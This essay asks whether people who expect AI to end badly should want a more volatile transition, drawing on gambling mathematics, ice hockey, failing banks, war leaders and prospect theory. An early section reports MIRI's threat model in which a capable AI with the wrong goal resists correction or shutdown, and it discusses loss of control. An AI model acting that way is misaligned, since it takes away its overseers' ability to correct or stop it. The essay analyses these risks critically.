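# Should people who expect AI to go badly want a more volatile transition?

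## The argument and what it assumes

Some researchers expect the arrival of very capable AI to end in disaster, possibly human extinction. Most people dislike disruptions such as a serious accident, a financial crash or a sudden change of government, partly because they make the future harder to foresee. That objection is much weaker for someone who already foresees a catastrophe. If the expected outcome is bad enough, anything that widens the range of possible outcomes seems to offer a chance of a better one with little downside. By this reasoning, people who are pessimistic about AI should want its arrival to be more volatile.

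A football team that is one goal down with two minutes left often reasons the same way and sends its goalkeeper upfield for a corner kick. This leaves the net empty, and over many matches the team may well concede more goals than it scores by doing it. But losing by two is hardly worse than losing by one, and an equaliser would earn a draw. The same move would be foolish for a team that is one goal up.

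Writers on AI seldom defend the whole argument, so any full statement of it must combine claims that different people hold. Pessimists contribute the expectation that AI will go badly.

### Who expects AI to go badly

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals other than the ones its developers meant it to have. If such a system is capable enough, people may lose control of it, meaning they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Misalignment and loss of control both come in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss-of-control events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Pessimists worry about the most severe and persistent events, in which the harm reaches everyone and nobody can stop it.

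The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem for two decades, thinks that current methods lead to that corner. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, first argues that progress will not stop at human level, because computers run faster than brains, are easier to enlarge and can help to redesign themselves. It then argues that a system able to finish long and difficult tasks must keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles, much as a chess engine keeps playing to win whatever its opponent tries. But an attempt to change the system's goal or switch it off is also an obstacle. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction, even without a human-like fear of death.

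Much then depends on whether developers can give a system the right goal, and MIRI thinks they cannot. Developers train a modern AI system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing goals into it, so they may not know what is producing the behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who left many descendants but produced people who crave sugar and fat. Engineers normally fix such surprises after something fails, but MIRI expects no second attempt with a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI wants governments to halt development, which differs from widening the range of outcomes because it pushes in one chosen direction.

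Few others give such high figures. Scribner (2026) collected estimates in September for *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)*, and the highest is 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. "Doom" means extinction to some of these people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society to others, so they are not all estimating the same event. The estimates also change over time. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said "more than 50%" in April 2024 and 10% to 20% in August 2026, and he describes all such figures as wild guesses. At the low end, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of a book that sets out MIRI's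 position, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and perhaps 8% for AI causing the same outcome in other ways.

Surveys of researchers also find estimates far below MIRI's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. For the version that asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average up.

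The organisers of a public event at Harvard later asked their audience nearly the same question and got a mean answer of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also notes that the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. That addition matters directly to the case for volatility. MIRI's 90% is also an estimate of what happens if nobody intervenes. Most of the other figures are estimates of what will actually happen, so they already include the chance that an accident, a treaty or a crash changes the course. Someone could consistently put the risk at 20% overall and much higher if nothing changes the course.

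O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities is misleading, because it treats them as if they could see the future and hides how unsure they are. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These results conflict less with the earlier survey than they may seem to, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation.

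Both surveys predate the systems of 2026, and several well-placed people have since sounded more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long believed that AI could progress gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, though the journalist Shendruk (2026), who quotes him in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the number. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. A majority of the national security experts surveyed for the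 Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) grants that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics but doubts that it can sustain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human help. Employees of the AI companies say that their employers believe they may be close to automating AI research, so Klainerman and the companies expect different things within a few years. Another mathematician, Gowers (2026), explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because he did not know how worried to be.

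Past accuracy is little help in choosing among these people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The case for volatility applies only to people who think AI will probably go badly if the transition is left undisturbed. MIRI's leadership is plainly in that group, and so was roughly half of the Harvard audience. A person who gives catastrophe a 10% chance has every reason to want the risk lower but, like the team that is one goal up, still expects things to turn out well.

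### The terms and the premises

In the football match, the *outcome* is the final score. The *threshold* is the level an outcome must reach to count as success, with little credit for a near miss. For the losing team, it is a draw. The *floor* is the worst possible outcome. In a knockout match every defeat counts the same, so a losing team is already at the floor. In a league where goal difference can decide who is relegated, a heavy defeat is worse than a narrow one, so a team that is losing narrowly is still above the floor.

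The *baseline* is the course people expect events to take without a shock or intervention. A *shock* is a large event, deliberate or not, that pushes events off the baseline.

The argument depends on *variance*, which is how widely the possible final outcomes spread around their average. This is easy to confuse with *volatility*, which is how sharply events swing along the way. Share prices can swing all year and still close where they would have closed anyway. A quiet committee vote can decide which of two very different futures follows. A turbulent few years matter to the argument only if they widen the range of possible final outcomes.

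In these terms it has four premises:

1. The baseline falls short of success.
2. The baseline lies near the floor.
3. The shock widens the spread of final outcomes without lowering their average much.
4. Those who want the shock can judge its effects.

If all four hold, the pessimist has a reason to want the shock.

Premises 1 and 2 are separate because a future can fail without being close to the worst. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a self-described optimist about AI, considers a future bad if AI or a small unelected group controls humanity, even if people are materially well off. Someone who expects that future has a baseline below the threshold but still has a great deal to lose, whereas someone who expects extinction has much less to lose unless some futures are worse than extinction.

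Premise 3 requires a quantity that varies by degree. If the only outcomes were survival, scored as one, and extinction, scored as zero, the average would equal the chance of survival, so no shock could raise that chance without raising the average. The spread must therefore be in something that affects survival, such as how well prepared governments and developers are when a dangerous system arrives. A shock might leave them far better or far worse prepared without changing the average level of preparation. If humanity survives only above a certain level, the wider spread helps as long as some of the possible results reach it.

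Shocks can also lower the average, and the same essay describes a hypothetical sequence that would. Job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in an attack of limited size. A frightened US government restricts the newest models to laboratories and national security work, China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a short-lived lead and is tempted to strike first. A pessimist might have welcomed several of these events at the time. One invented story cannot show what shocks do on average, since others might end well. But the essay's guess is that if AI does go badly, it will most likely be through a similar mix of causes, and it lists "wild swings" between rapid deployment and sudden restriction among them.

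Premise 4 may be the hardest for the pessimist to meet. Judging a shock means comparing the possible futures with it to those without it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, which makes even the futures without the shock hard to assess. The same change can also have both good and bad effects. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted actors makes misuse harder but also concentrates power. How good the pessimist's judgement has to be depends on what it is used for.

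### Welcoming a shock, allowing it and causing it

Wanting a shock can mean being glad when it happens, choosing not to prevent it, or causing it. Suppose a fire destroys a factory that makes most of the world's AI chips, and AI development slows down for two years as a result. A pessimist who wonders whether to welcome the fire is asking whether the world is better off, counting the people it hurt. A mistaken answer does no harm unless someone acts on it.

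Suppose the same pessimist had been in the factory a week earlier, as a safety inspector, and had noticed that the sprinklers did not work. The fire and its consequences for AI are the same as before, but the inspector has a duty to the people in the building, and reporting the fault takes almost no effort. Staying silent would risk their lives because of a forecast about AI. Some failures to prevent a shock look less bad. A legislator who votes against rescuing a bankrupt AI company also lets a shock happen, but the rescue would cost public money, and perhaps nobody was entitled to it.

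Setting the fire raises further difficulties, because law and ordinary morality treat arson as worse than failing to stop a fire, whatever the arsonist hoped to achieve. People also respond differently to arson than to an accident. They look for someone to punish, and they may come to distrust everyone who shares the arsonist's fears about AI, including those trying to persuade governments by lawful means. The pessimist has to take these responses into account, since they can lower the average outcome even if the damage to the factory is identical. A pessimist could therefore be right about how an accidental fire would affect the future of AI but wrong about arson.

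## A gambler who must reach a target

Suppose someone owes $40 by tomorrow morning, has only $20, and can raise the rest only at a casino. Any total below $40 is a failure, so leaving with $19 is no better than leaving with nothing. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how such a person should bet. In the simplest version, the gambler chooses a stake for each bet and either wins or loses that amount, with the same chance of winning every time. Play continues until the gambler reaches the target or runs out of money.

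Dubins and Savage proved that if each bet is more likely to lose than to win, no strategy gives a gambler a better chance of reaching a target than *bold play*, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A bold player with $20 and a target of $40 stakes all $20. With $30, the same player stakes $10 and, if that loses, stakes the remaining $20. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) reviews this result and later work on it.

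### Roulette

An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black and 2 green, so a bet on red wins 18 times in 38, or 47.4% of the time. A bold player who stakes $20 on red in a single bet therefore has a 47.4% chance of turning it into $40. A cautious player who stakes $1 at a time has about a 10.8% chance.

The cautious player's figure comes from a standard formula for a gambler who starts halfway to the target and always stakes the same amount. The chance of reaching the target is 1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)ⁿ), where *p* is the chance of winning a bet, *q* is the chance of losing it, and *n* is the starting money divided by the stake. For $1 bets, *n* is 20 and (*q*/*p*)ⁿ is about 8.2, so the chance of success is about 1 in 9.2. The table also shows results for odds that favour the player by the same margin.

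| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching $40 if each bet wins 47.4% of the time | Chance if each bet wins 52.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| $10 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| $5 | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| $1 | 10.8% | 89.2% |

Small bets do badly at a real casino because the house keeps, on average, about 5.3 cents of every dollar staked. The bold player stakes $20 once and loses $1.05 on average. The cautious player makes about 298 bets of $1 before the game ends and loses $15.66 on average. When the odds favour the player, a long series of small bets helps the player instead, and Schweinsberg credits the mathematician Sheldon Ross with proving that $1 bets are then the best strategy.

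So at a real casino, bold play gives the player a better average result as well as a wider spread, because it shortens a game in which every bet loses money on average. The nearest parallel in AI would be someone who thinks ordinary development adds a little danger every month, which would make a long, quiet approach the worst one. Even that person should want a shock only if it would end or reduce the monthly danger. A shock that left development running as before would be more like an extra bet.

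A deadline can justify bold play even when the odds are good. In *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) consider a gambler who has $100, needs $200 and wins 60% of bets. Staking everything at once succeeds 60% of the time. Staking about a tenth of the current total each time succeeds 99.99% of the time but takes about 45 bets on average. If there is time for only one bet before the deadline, the gambler has to stake the full $100 and accept the 60% chance. For longer deadlines, they work backwards from the final bet to calculate the best stake for each sum of money and number of bets left.

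Bold play can also fail when the casino caps the stakes. Suppose the target is $100, the cap is $30 and the gambler has $49. If he stakes $30 and loses, he has $19, and three straight wins would bring him only to $98. If he stakes $29 and loses, he has $20, and three straight wins would bring him to $100. When wins are rare enough, the extra dollar left after a loss matters more than the extra dollar staked, so the smaller bet is better. Schweinsberg proves that for some caps, whenever the odds are against the player, there is a sum of money at which the boldest permitted bet is a mistake. So "take the biggest risk available" is not a safe summary of Dubins and Savage, and a gambler in a losing game still needs to know its rules in detail.

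### Pulling the goalie

Ice hockey can test the reasoning in a setting where a gamble does lower the average. A coach may replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker at any time. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Once a team pulls its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%.

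Pulling the goalkeeper triples a team's scoring rate but multiplies its opponent's by more than six, so a coach who cared only about goal difference would never do it. But the league ranks teams by points, and a team gets no points for losing in normal time, whether by one goal or by five. Asness and Brown worked backwards from the last ten seconds of a game, comparing the points a team could expect with its goalkeeper on the ice and off it. They found that a team one goal down should pull the goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 13 minutes left. A team that always followed this advice would earn about four more points a season than a team that never pulled its goalkeeper. In 2015–16, four more points would have put either of two teams into the playoffs.

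Coaches at the time usually waited until about the last minute. Asness and Brown suggest that coaches are protecting their reputations, since critics will blame one who pulls the goalkeeper early and loses 5–0 but forgive one who waits and loses 2–1. Coaches have since moved closer to the model's timing. According to an analysis by Meghan Hall, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*, the average pull came with 1:13 left in 2013–14 and 1:37 left in the season to March 2021. Over the same period, the share of one-goal deficits that teams erased with the goalkeeper off rose from 13.5% to 18.1%. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, now says that a team one goal down does statistically better to pull the goalkeeper with two and a half minutes left.

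Goals into an empty net, the risk a team takes when it pulls its goalie, rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*. All of this evidence fits the model's general direction, but it does not confirm the figure of 6:10, because the averages are still far from it.

The best time to pull the goalkeeper also depends on where the puck is. Zaman and Tan, in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie*, assume that a coach who pulls the goalkeeper cannot reverse the decision for about a minute. Under that assumption, a team one goal down should pull the goalkeeper with 9:10 left if play restarts near the opponent's goal, but wait until the last ten seconds if it restarts near its own. If the coach can reverse the decision within 20 seconds, the best time when play restarts near the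 opponent's goal is with 15 minutes left.

So a coach whose team is certainly losing can still be wrong to gamble at a particular moment. Coaches can see the puck and can estimate scoring rates from thousands of earlier games, but a pessimist about AI has no comparable record of shocks, and many shocks would be irreversible.

### Companies that are running out of money

Common startup advice follows the same logic. A company should take high-variance risks if it is "default dead", meaning that it will run out of money before it makes a profit unless something changes, and avoid them if it is "default alive".

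The terms come from an essay by the startup investor Paul Graham (2015), but the advice does not. Graham wants founders to work out which kind of company they have while they still have time to change course. He mostly tells them to avoid hiring too fast, to have a plan for surviving without new investment and to improve a product that customers only moderately like. These steps raise the company's average prospects and often reduce its risks.

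Graham discusses "kill-or-cure strategies", which he considers optimal for venture capitalists because they own parts of many companies, so one great success can pay for a number of failures. Founders usually have one company and "want above all to survive". Humanity has no portfolio either, though a founder whose company is already doomed might still prefer a long shot to nothing. Graham's essay is a reminder to look for a better option first, which for people who are pessimistic about AI would be a measure intended to make the transition safer, such as MIRI's proposed halt.

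People often illustrate the maxim with a story about FedEx. In the early 1970s the company had $5,000 left and owed $24,000 for the next week's fuel. Its founder, Fred Smith, had just failed to get money from the defence contractor General Dynamics. He took the $5,000 to Las Vegas, won $27,000 at blackjack and kept the planes flying.

Priceonomics traces the story to a book by Roger Frock, the company's chief operating officer at the time. Frock recalls finding $32,000 in the account on the Monday and asking Smith how he could have risked the last $5,000. "What difference did it make?" Smith replied, explaining that the planes could not have flown without fuel anyway. Smith has repeated the story in interviews, so Frock is not the only source, but nobody except Smith knows exactly what happened in Las Vegas.

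The story is a very good example of someone reasoning about a threshold. Smith thought $5,000 was worth no more to the company than nothing, because it would not buy the fuel. But even with fair odds, no betting system turns $5,000 into $24,000 more than about 21% of the time. People also retell the story because Smith won, and a founder who lost the last of the company's money at blackjack would have little reason to mention it.

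The win paid for roughly a week of operations, so it did not rescue the company by itself, either. Employees then put off cashing their pay cheques, and the company took several more months to secure the large investments and loans that kept it going. Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack* quotes Smith as saying that the $27,000 "wasn't decisive". The story also leaves out who would have borne the losses if the bet had failed, and it doesn't show whether humanity is in a position like a failing startup's.

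### A general model

The chance of success in each of these gambles depends on how far the expected result falls short of the threshold and how widely the possible results spread around it. According to *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011), when many plays remain in a game, a team's chance of winning depends on its expected margin of victory divided by the standard deviation of that margin (the square root of the variance). An underdog's expected margin is negative, so a larger standard deviation brings the ratio closer to zero and improves the team's chances.

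In one of Skinner's examples, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Its opponent takes only two-point shots and makes 55% of them. If the weaker team switches entirely to three-point shots, its expected score falls by 10% but the variance rises by 90%. With 20 possessions left, the switch is worth making once the team is about eight points behind. If the deficit is smaller, the lower average outweighs the wider spread.

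The rule also applies to anything that varies by degree, including preparation for a dangerous AI system. Suppose the quality of the outcome follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and success means a result above zero. The chance of success is then Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The numbers in the next table are illustrations, not estimates.

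| Situation | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's baseline | −1.5 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Shock doubles the spread | −1.5 | 2 | 22.7% |
| Shock doubles the spread and lowers the mean | −3 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Optimist's baseline | +1.5 | 1 | 93.3% |
| Shock doubles the spread | +1.5 | 2 | 77.3% |

Doubling the spread without changing the mean more than triples the pessimist's chance and lowers the optimist's by 16 percentage points. Economists call this kind of change a *mean-preserving spread*. If a shock doubles the spread but also lowers the pessimist's mean from −1.5 to −3, the gain disappears, and any larger drop in the mean would leave the pessimist worse off than before.

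People who disagree about the risk should therefore disagree about shocks. In this model, if someone puts the chance of extinction at 90% if nothing intervenes, a shock that doubles the spread cuts that figure to about 74%. For someone who starts at 20%, the same shock raises the risk to about 34%. However wide the spread becomes, the chance of success stays below 50% as long as the mean is below the threshold. A chance above 50% requires raising the mean, which is what ordinary safety work tries to do.

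The bell curve is a generous assumption, because it spreads results upwards as much as downwards and always leaves some chance of success. If the baseline were instead certain to end at −1.5, and a shock created an even chance of −2.5 or −0.5, the shock would widen the spread without changing the average, but success would still be impossible. A pessimist needs some reason to think that a shock could lead to success, not just to a better result than the baseline.

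The model also counts all failures as equally bad. Asness and Brown compare pulling the goalkeeper with holding a call option, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share is well below that price and the option is about to expire, the owner benefits if the share price becomes more volatile. However far the share falls, the owner can lose only what the option cost. The pessimist is in a similar position only if the baseline is already close to the worst possible outcome. When the spread doubles in the model, the chance of a result below −4 rises from 0.6% to 10.6%. This increase is irrelevant if everything below zero means extinction, but very important if some failures are much worse than others.

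### When only survival or extinction is possible

Some people who think about humanity's long-term future do reason in terms of a single threshold. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) recommends a rule of thumb called *maxipok* for people who want to do the most good impartially. Under this rule, they maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

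MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Against Maxipok* that the rule assumes possible futures fall into two clusters, with little in between. They think early decisions, such as which values people build into powerful AI, could make a surviving civilisation permanently better or worse. They give the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. Maxipok favours the world government, although the expected value of the future would fall from 99% of its potential to 95%. If they are right, a pessimist who looks only at the chance of survival may welcome a shock that makes the surviving futures worse.

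Under maxipok, however, a shock is worth favouring only if it makes an OK outcome more likely, whatever it does to variance. When there are only two possible outcomes, variance has no separate role because it depends entirely on the chance of survival, *p*. If survival scores one and extinction scores zero, the average outcome is *p*. Survival lies 1 − *p* above that average and extinction lies *p* below it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

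This means that *p*, the chance of survival, completely determines the variance. A 10% chance has a variance of 0.09, and no shock can change that variance without changing the chance. Raising the chance to 20% increases the variance to 0.16, so a pessimist who improves the odds also raises the variance, but only as a by-product. Above 50%, the variance falls as survival becomes more likely. Asking for "more variance" therefore adds nothing to asking for "a higher chance of survival".

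The $20 gambler is in this position, since the game can end only with $40 or nothing. Bold play raises the chance of success from 10.8% to 47.4%, so it necessarily raises the average too. The bell-curve model avoids this problem because its spread is in preparation rather than survival. A pessimist who relies on that model must say what varies by degree and why a shock would spread it out, since neither follows from the claim that AI will probably kill everyone.

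A shock can also make forecasts much more volatile without changing the final odds. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a shock will move it to either 2% or 18% with equal probability. Before the shock, the overall chance is still 10% and the variance of the final outcome is still 0.09. People just learn earlier whether their odds are better or worse. That helps only if someone can act on the information, for example by halting a project that turns out to leave only a 2% chance of survival.

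## Failing banks and leaders losing wars

If FedEx had gone bankrupt, its last $5,000 would have gone to its creditors. So when Fred Smith took the cash to Las Vegas, he was largely gambling with their money. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*. Someone who is already ruined gambles, keeps the gains if the gamble succeeds, and leaves other people with the losses if it fails.

### An insolvent bank

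Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has only $95 million in cash. It is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. If a regulator closes the bank today, the owners get nothing and a government insurance fund pays the missing $5 million. The owners do not have to pay it because the law limits their losses to what they invested.

A property developer now asks the bank for a $20 million loan. The project has a 25% chance of succeeding and paying the bank back $50 million, and a 75% chance of paying back nothing. The average repayment is $12.5 million, so the loan loses $7.5 million on average.

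| | Bank's assets | Owners receive | Insurance fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank closes today | $95m | $0 | $5m |
| Loan succeeds (25%) | $125m | $25m | $0 |
| Loan fails (75%) | $75m | $0 | $25m |
| Average with the loan | $87.5m | $6.25m | $18.75m |

The owners gain $6.25 million on average by making this bad loan, while the fund's average bill rises by $13.75 million. A safe loan that turned $20 million into $21 million would be better for the bank but worthless to the owners, because the bank would still be $4 million short.

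If the same bank had $130 million in cash, the owners would have $30 million of their own to lose. The loan would leave them with either $60 million or $10 million, for an average of $22.5 million, so they would do better to refuse it. The owners of the insolvent bank want the loan because they can't lose any more, but the insurance fund can, since its bill could rise from $5 million to $25 million.

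Insured depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is lending like this, so they may not withdraw their money. This is an example of *moral hazard*, in which protection from losses encourages people to take more risk.

### The savings and loan crisis

In the 1980s, the US government left hundreds of lenders in roughly this position. Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits and lent the money as home mortgages, mostly at fixed interest rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, S&Ls had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 S&Ls were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks.

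A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured S&Ls had only $6.3 billion. Many officials thought the problem would disappear once interest rates fell, and the Reagan administration opposed spending public money on it. Regulators therefore let insolvent S&Ls stay open. They lowered the amount of capital that S&Ls had to hold and relaxed the accounting rules, which made many S&Ls look healthier than they were. Congress and several states also allowed S&Ls to make riskier investments, and Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account.

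The industry's assets grew by 56% over the next three years. S&Ls put money into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks risky loans to property developers were probably the main cause of the later failures. An S&L could lend a developer the full appraised value of a project and add the interest and fees to the loan. A developer who needed $1 million for two years might borrow $1.28 million. The S&L would immediately pay itself the extra $280,000 and report it as income, so the loan looked profitable before the developer had built anything.

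These gambles also harmed healthy lenders. Insolvent S&Ls offered high interest rates to attract deposits, so sound banks in Texas had to pay an estimated half a percentage point more to keep theirs. Some banks lowered their lending standards to compete for borrowers.

Property prices then fell, and 1,043 S&Ls failed between 1986 and 1995. The final cost was about $153 billion, roughly six times the estimated cost of acting in early 1983, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion of it. Gambling by insolvent S&Ls explains only part of the difference. Fraud, inexperienced managers and a slump in the Southwest also contributed, and some of the S&Ls that failed had been solvent in 1982 or had not yet opened. The officials' hope also had some basis, since lower interest rates returned many traditional S&Ls to profit in 1983.

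High interest rates also ruined many mutual savings banks, similar lenders that the FDIC supervised. The FDIC had enough money to close some of them and restricted what others could do while they recovered. Their failures cost far less. The FDIC is judging its own record, but the comparison suggests that insolvent lenders cost the most where they were free to gamble.

Most troubled banks do not seem to gamble. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) studied US commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014. It counted a bank as distressed if it was in the lowest tenth on two measures: its capital relative to its assets, and its capital and earnings relative to the usual swings in its earnings. Over the following year, distressed banks typically became safer. They cut dividends, closed branches, raised new capital and reduced their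 share of bad loans. Even banks that later failed usually shrank first.

Possible reasons include pressure from regulators and managers' wish to keep their jobs. These results do not directly contradict the history of the S&Ls, which were not in the sample. Most of the distressed banks were also weak rather than insolvent, so their owners still had something to lose. But the study shows that being close to ruin is not enough to make an organisation gamble.

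### Leaders who are losing a war

A political leader can gamble with other people's lives in much the same way. Voters usually know less than their leader about whether a war is worth fighting and how well it is going. Downs and Rocke model this problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Voters can discourage reckless wars by threatening to remove any leader who loses one, but the same threat gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue. If the leader will lose office after either a modest defeat now or a heavy defeat later, even a small chance of victory makes it worthwhile for the leader to keep fighting, while soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences.

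In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argues that the temptation to gamble depends on the type of government. Democratic leaders who lose a war may lose office, but they seldom go to prison or die for it. Dictators can often suppress their opponents after a modest defeat. Goemans therefore expects both to settle when a war is going badly. He expects gambling from leaders of mixed regimes, which exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully suppress opposition. These leaders may face exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, so a heavy defeat is hardly any worse for them personally.

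Germany in the First World War is one of his cases. In February 1917 it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, although its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. They hoped to defeat Britain before American troops could make a difference. The United States declared war in April, and Germany lost the following year.

About 8% of leaders who left office by regular means later suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left by irregular means, such as a coup. Taking away a safe exit may prolong wars. In 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, and other rulers learned that they might not be safe abroad. Since then, leaders implicated in atrocities have been about seven times less likely than other leaders to flee into exile, and civil wars have lasted longer when such leaders were in power. This pattern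 is what one would expect if people gamble more when they have no tolerable way to stop, though these leaders and their wars may differ from others in ways that explain part of it.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

Bank owners and war leaders can gain from a bad gamble because other people bear much of the harm. But people also take bad gambles with their own money. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between imaginary sums of money. The sums were large for the time, when a typical Israeli family earned about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month.

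| Choice | Chose the gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of winning 4,000, or a certain gain of 3,000 | 20% | 80% |
| An 80% chance of losing 4,000, or a certain loss of 3,000 | 92% | 8% |
| After receiving 1,000: a 50% chance of winning 1,000 more, or a certain gain of 500 | 16% | 84% |
| After receiving 2,000: a 50% chance of losing 1,000, or a certain loss of 500 | 69% | 31% |

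The gamble in the second choice loses 3,200 on average, more than the certain loss of 3,000. But someone who could not afford to lose anything, like the gambler who owed $40, would still have good reason to take the 20% chance of losing nothing.

The last two choices are harder to defend as a pair. In both, the certain option leaves the person with 1,500 and the gamble leaves either 1,000 or 2,000. Most people in one group took the certain option when the wording mentioned gains, while most in another group gambled when it mentioned losses. No threshold can explain this, because the final amounts are identical.

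Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people who have not come to terms with a loss will accept gambles they would otherwise reject. They point to racecourses, where bets on long shots become more popular as the day goes on. By then many people have lost money and want to win it back.

People are more cautious about unlikely losses. Offered a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, 83% accepted the certain loss, much as people buy insurance. The bell-curve model favours a wider spread only for people who expect a catastrophe. But the experiments suggest that pessimists might favour a more volatile transition, and others oppose it, even if it were a bad gamble, so a shock's appeal to a pessimist is not evidence that the argument for volatility is sound.

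Later experiments largely confirm the original findings. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched for 94% of the questions, although most effects were smaller. In every country, people were more willing to gamble over losses than over gains in both pairs of choices in the table. When the possible outcomes were unlikely, with chances of 20% and 25%, this difference appeared in only three countries. Knowing about *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain, had little effect on what people chose.

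These experiments used hypothetical money, and people may choose differently when human survival is at stake. The results still give pessimists a reason to distrust their own enthusiasm for a long shot.

### When everyone shares the loss

Pessimists about AI can reply that, unlike the owners of an insolvent bank, they cannot leave the losses to others, because if AI kills everyone, it kills them too.

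If extinction is otherwise certain, this is a good answer to the worry about selfish gambling. In the bank example, the insurance fund could still lose another $20 million. If everyone is certain to die, nobody is in the fund's position, and any gamble that gives the pessimist a chance of survival gives everyone else one too.

The answer is weaker if survival is merely unlikely. A pessimist who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving, and who causes a shock to improve it, puts that 10% at risk on everyone's behalf. The pessimist shares the risk and may have no selfish motive, but can still be wrong about the odds. If the true risk is only 20%, a shock like the one in the bell-curve model makes everyone's prospects worse, including those of people who would have refused the gamble. A bank's owners can check its accounts to see whether it is insolvent, but the pessimist has no comparable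 way to check the risk from AI, and well-informed people disagree about it.

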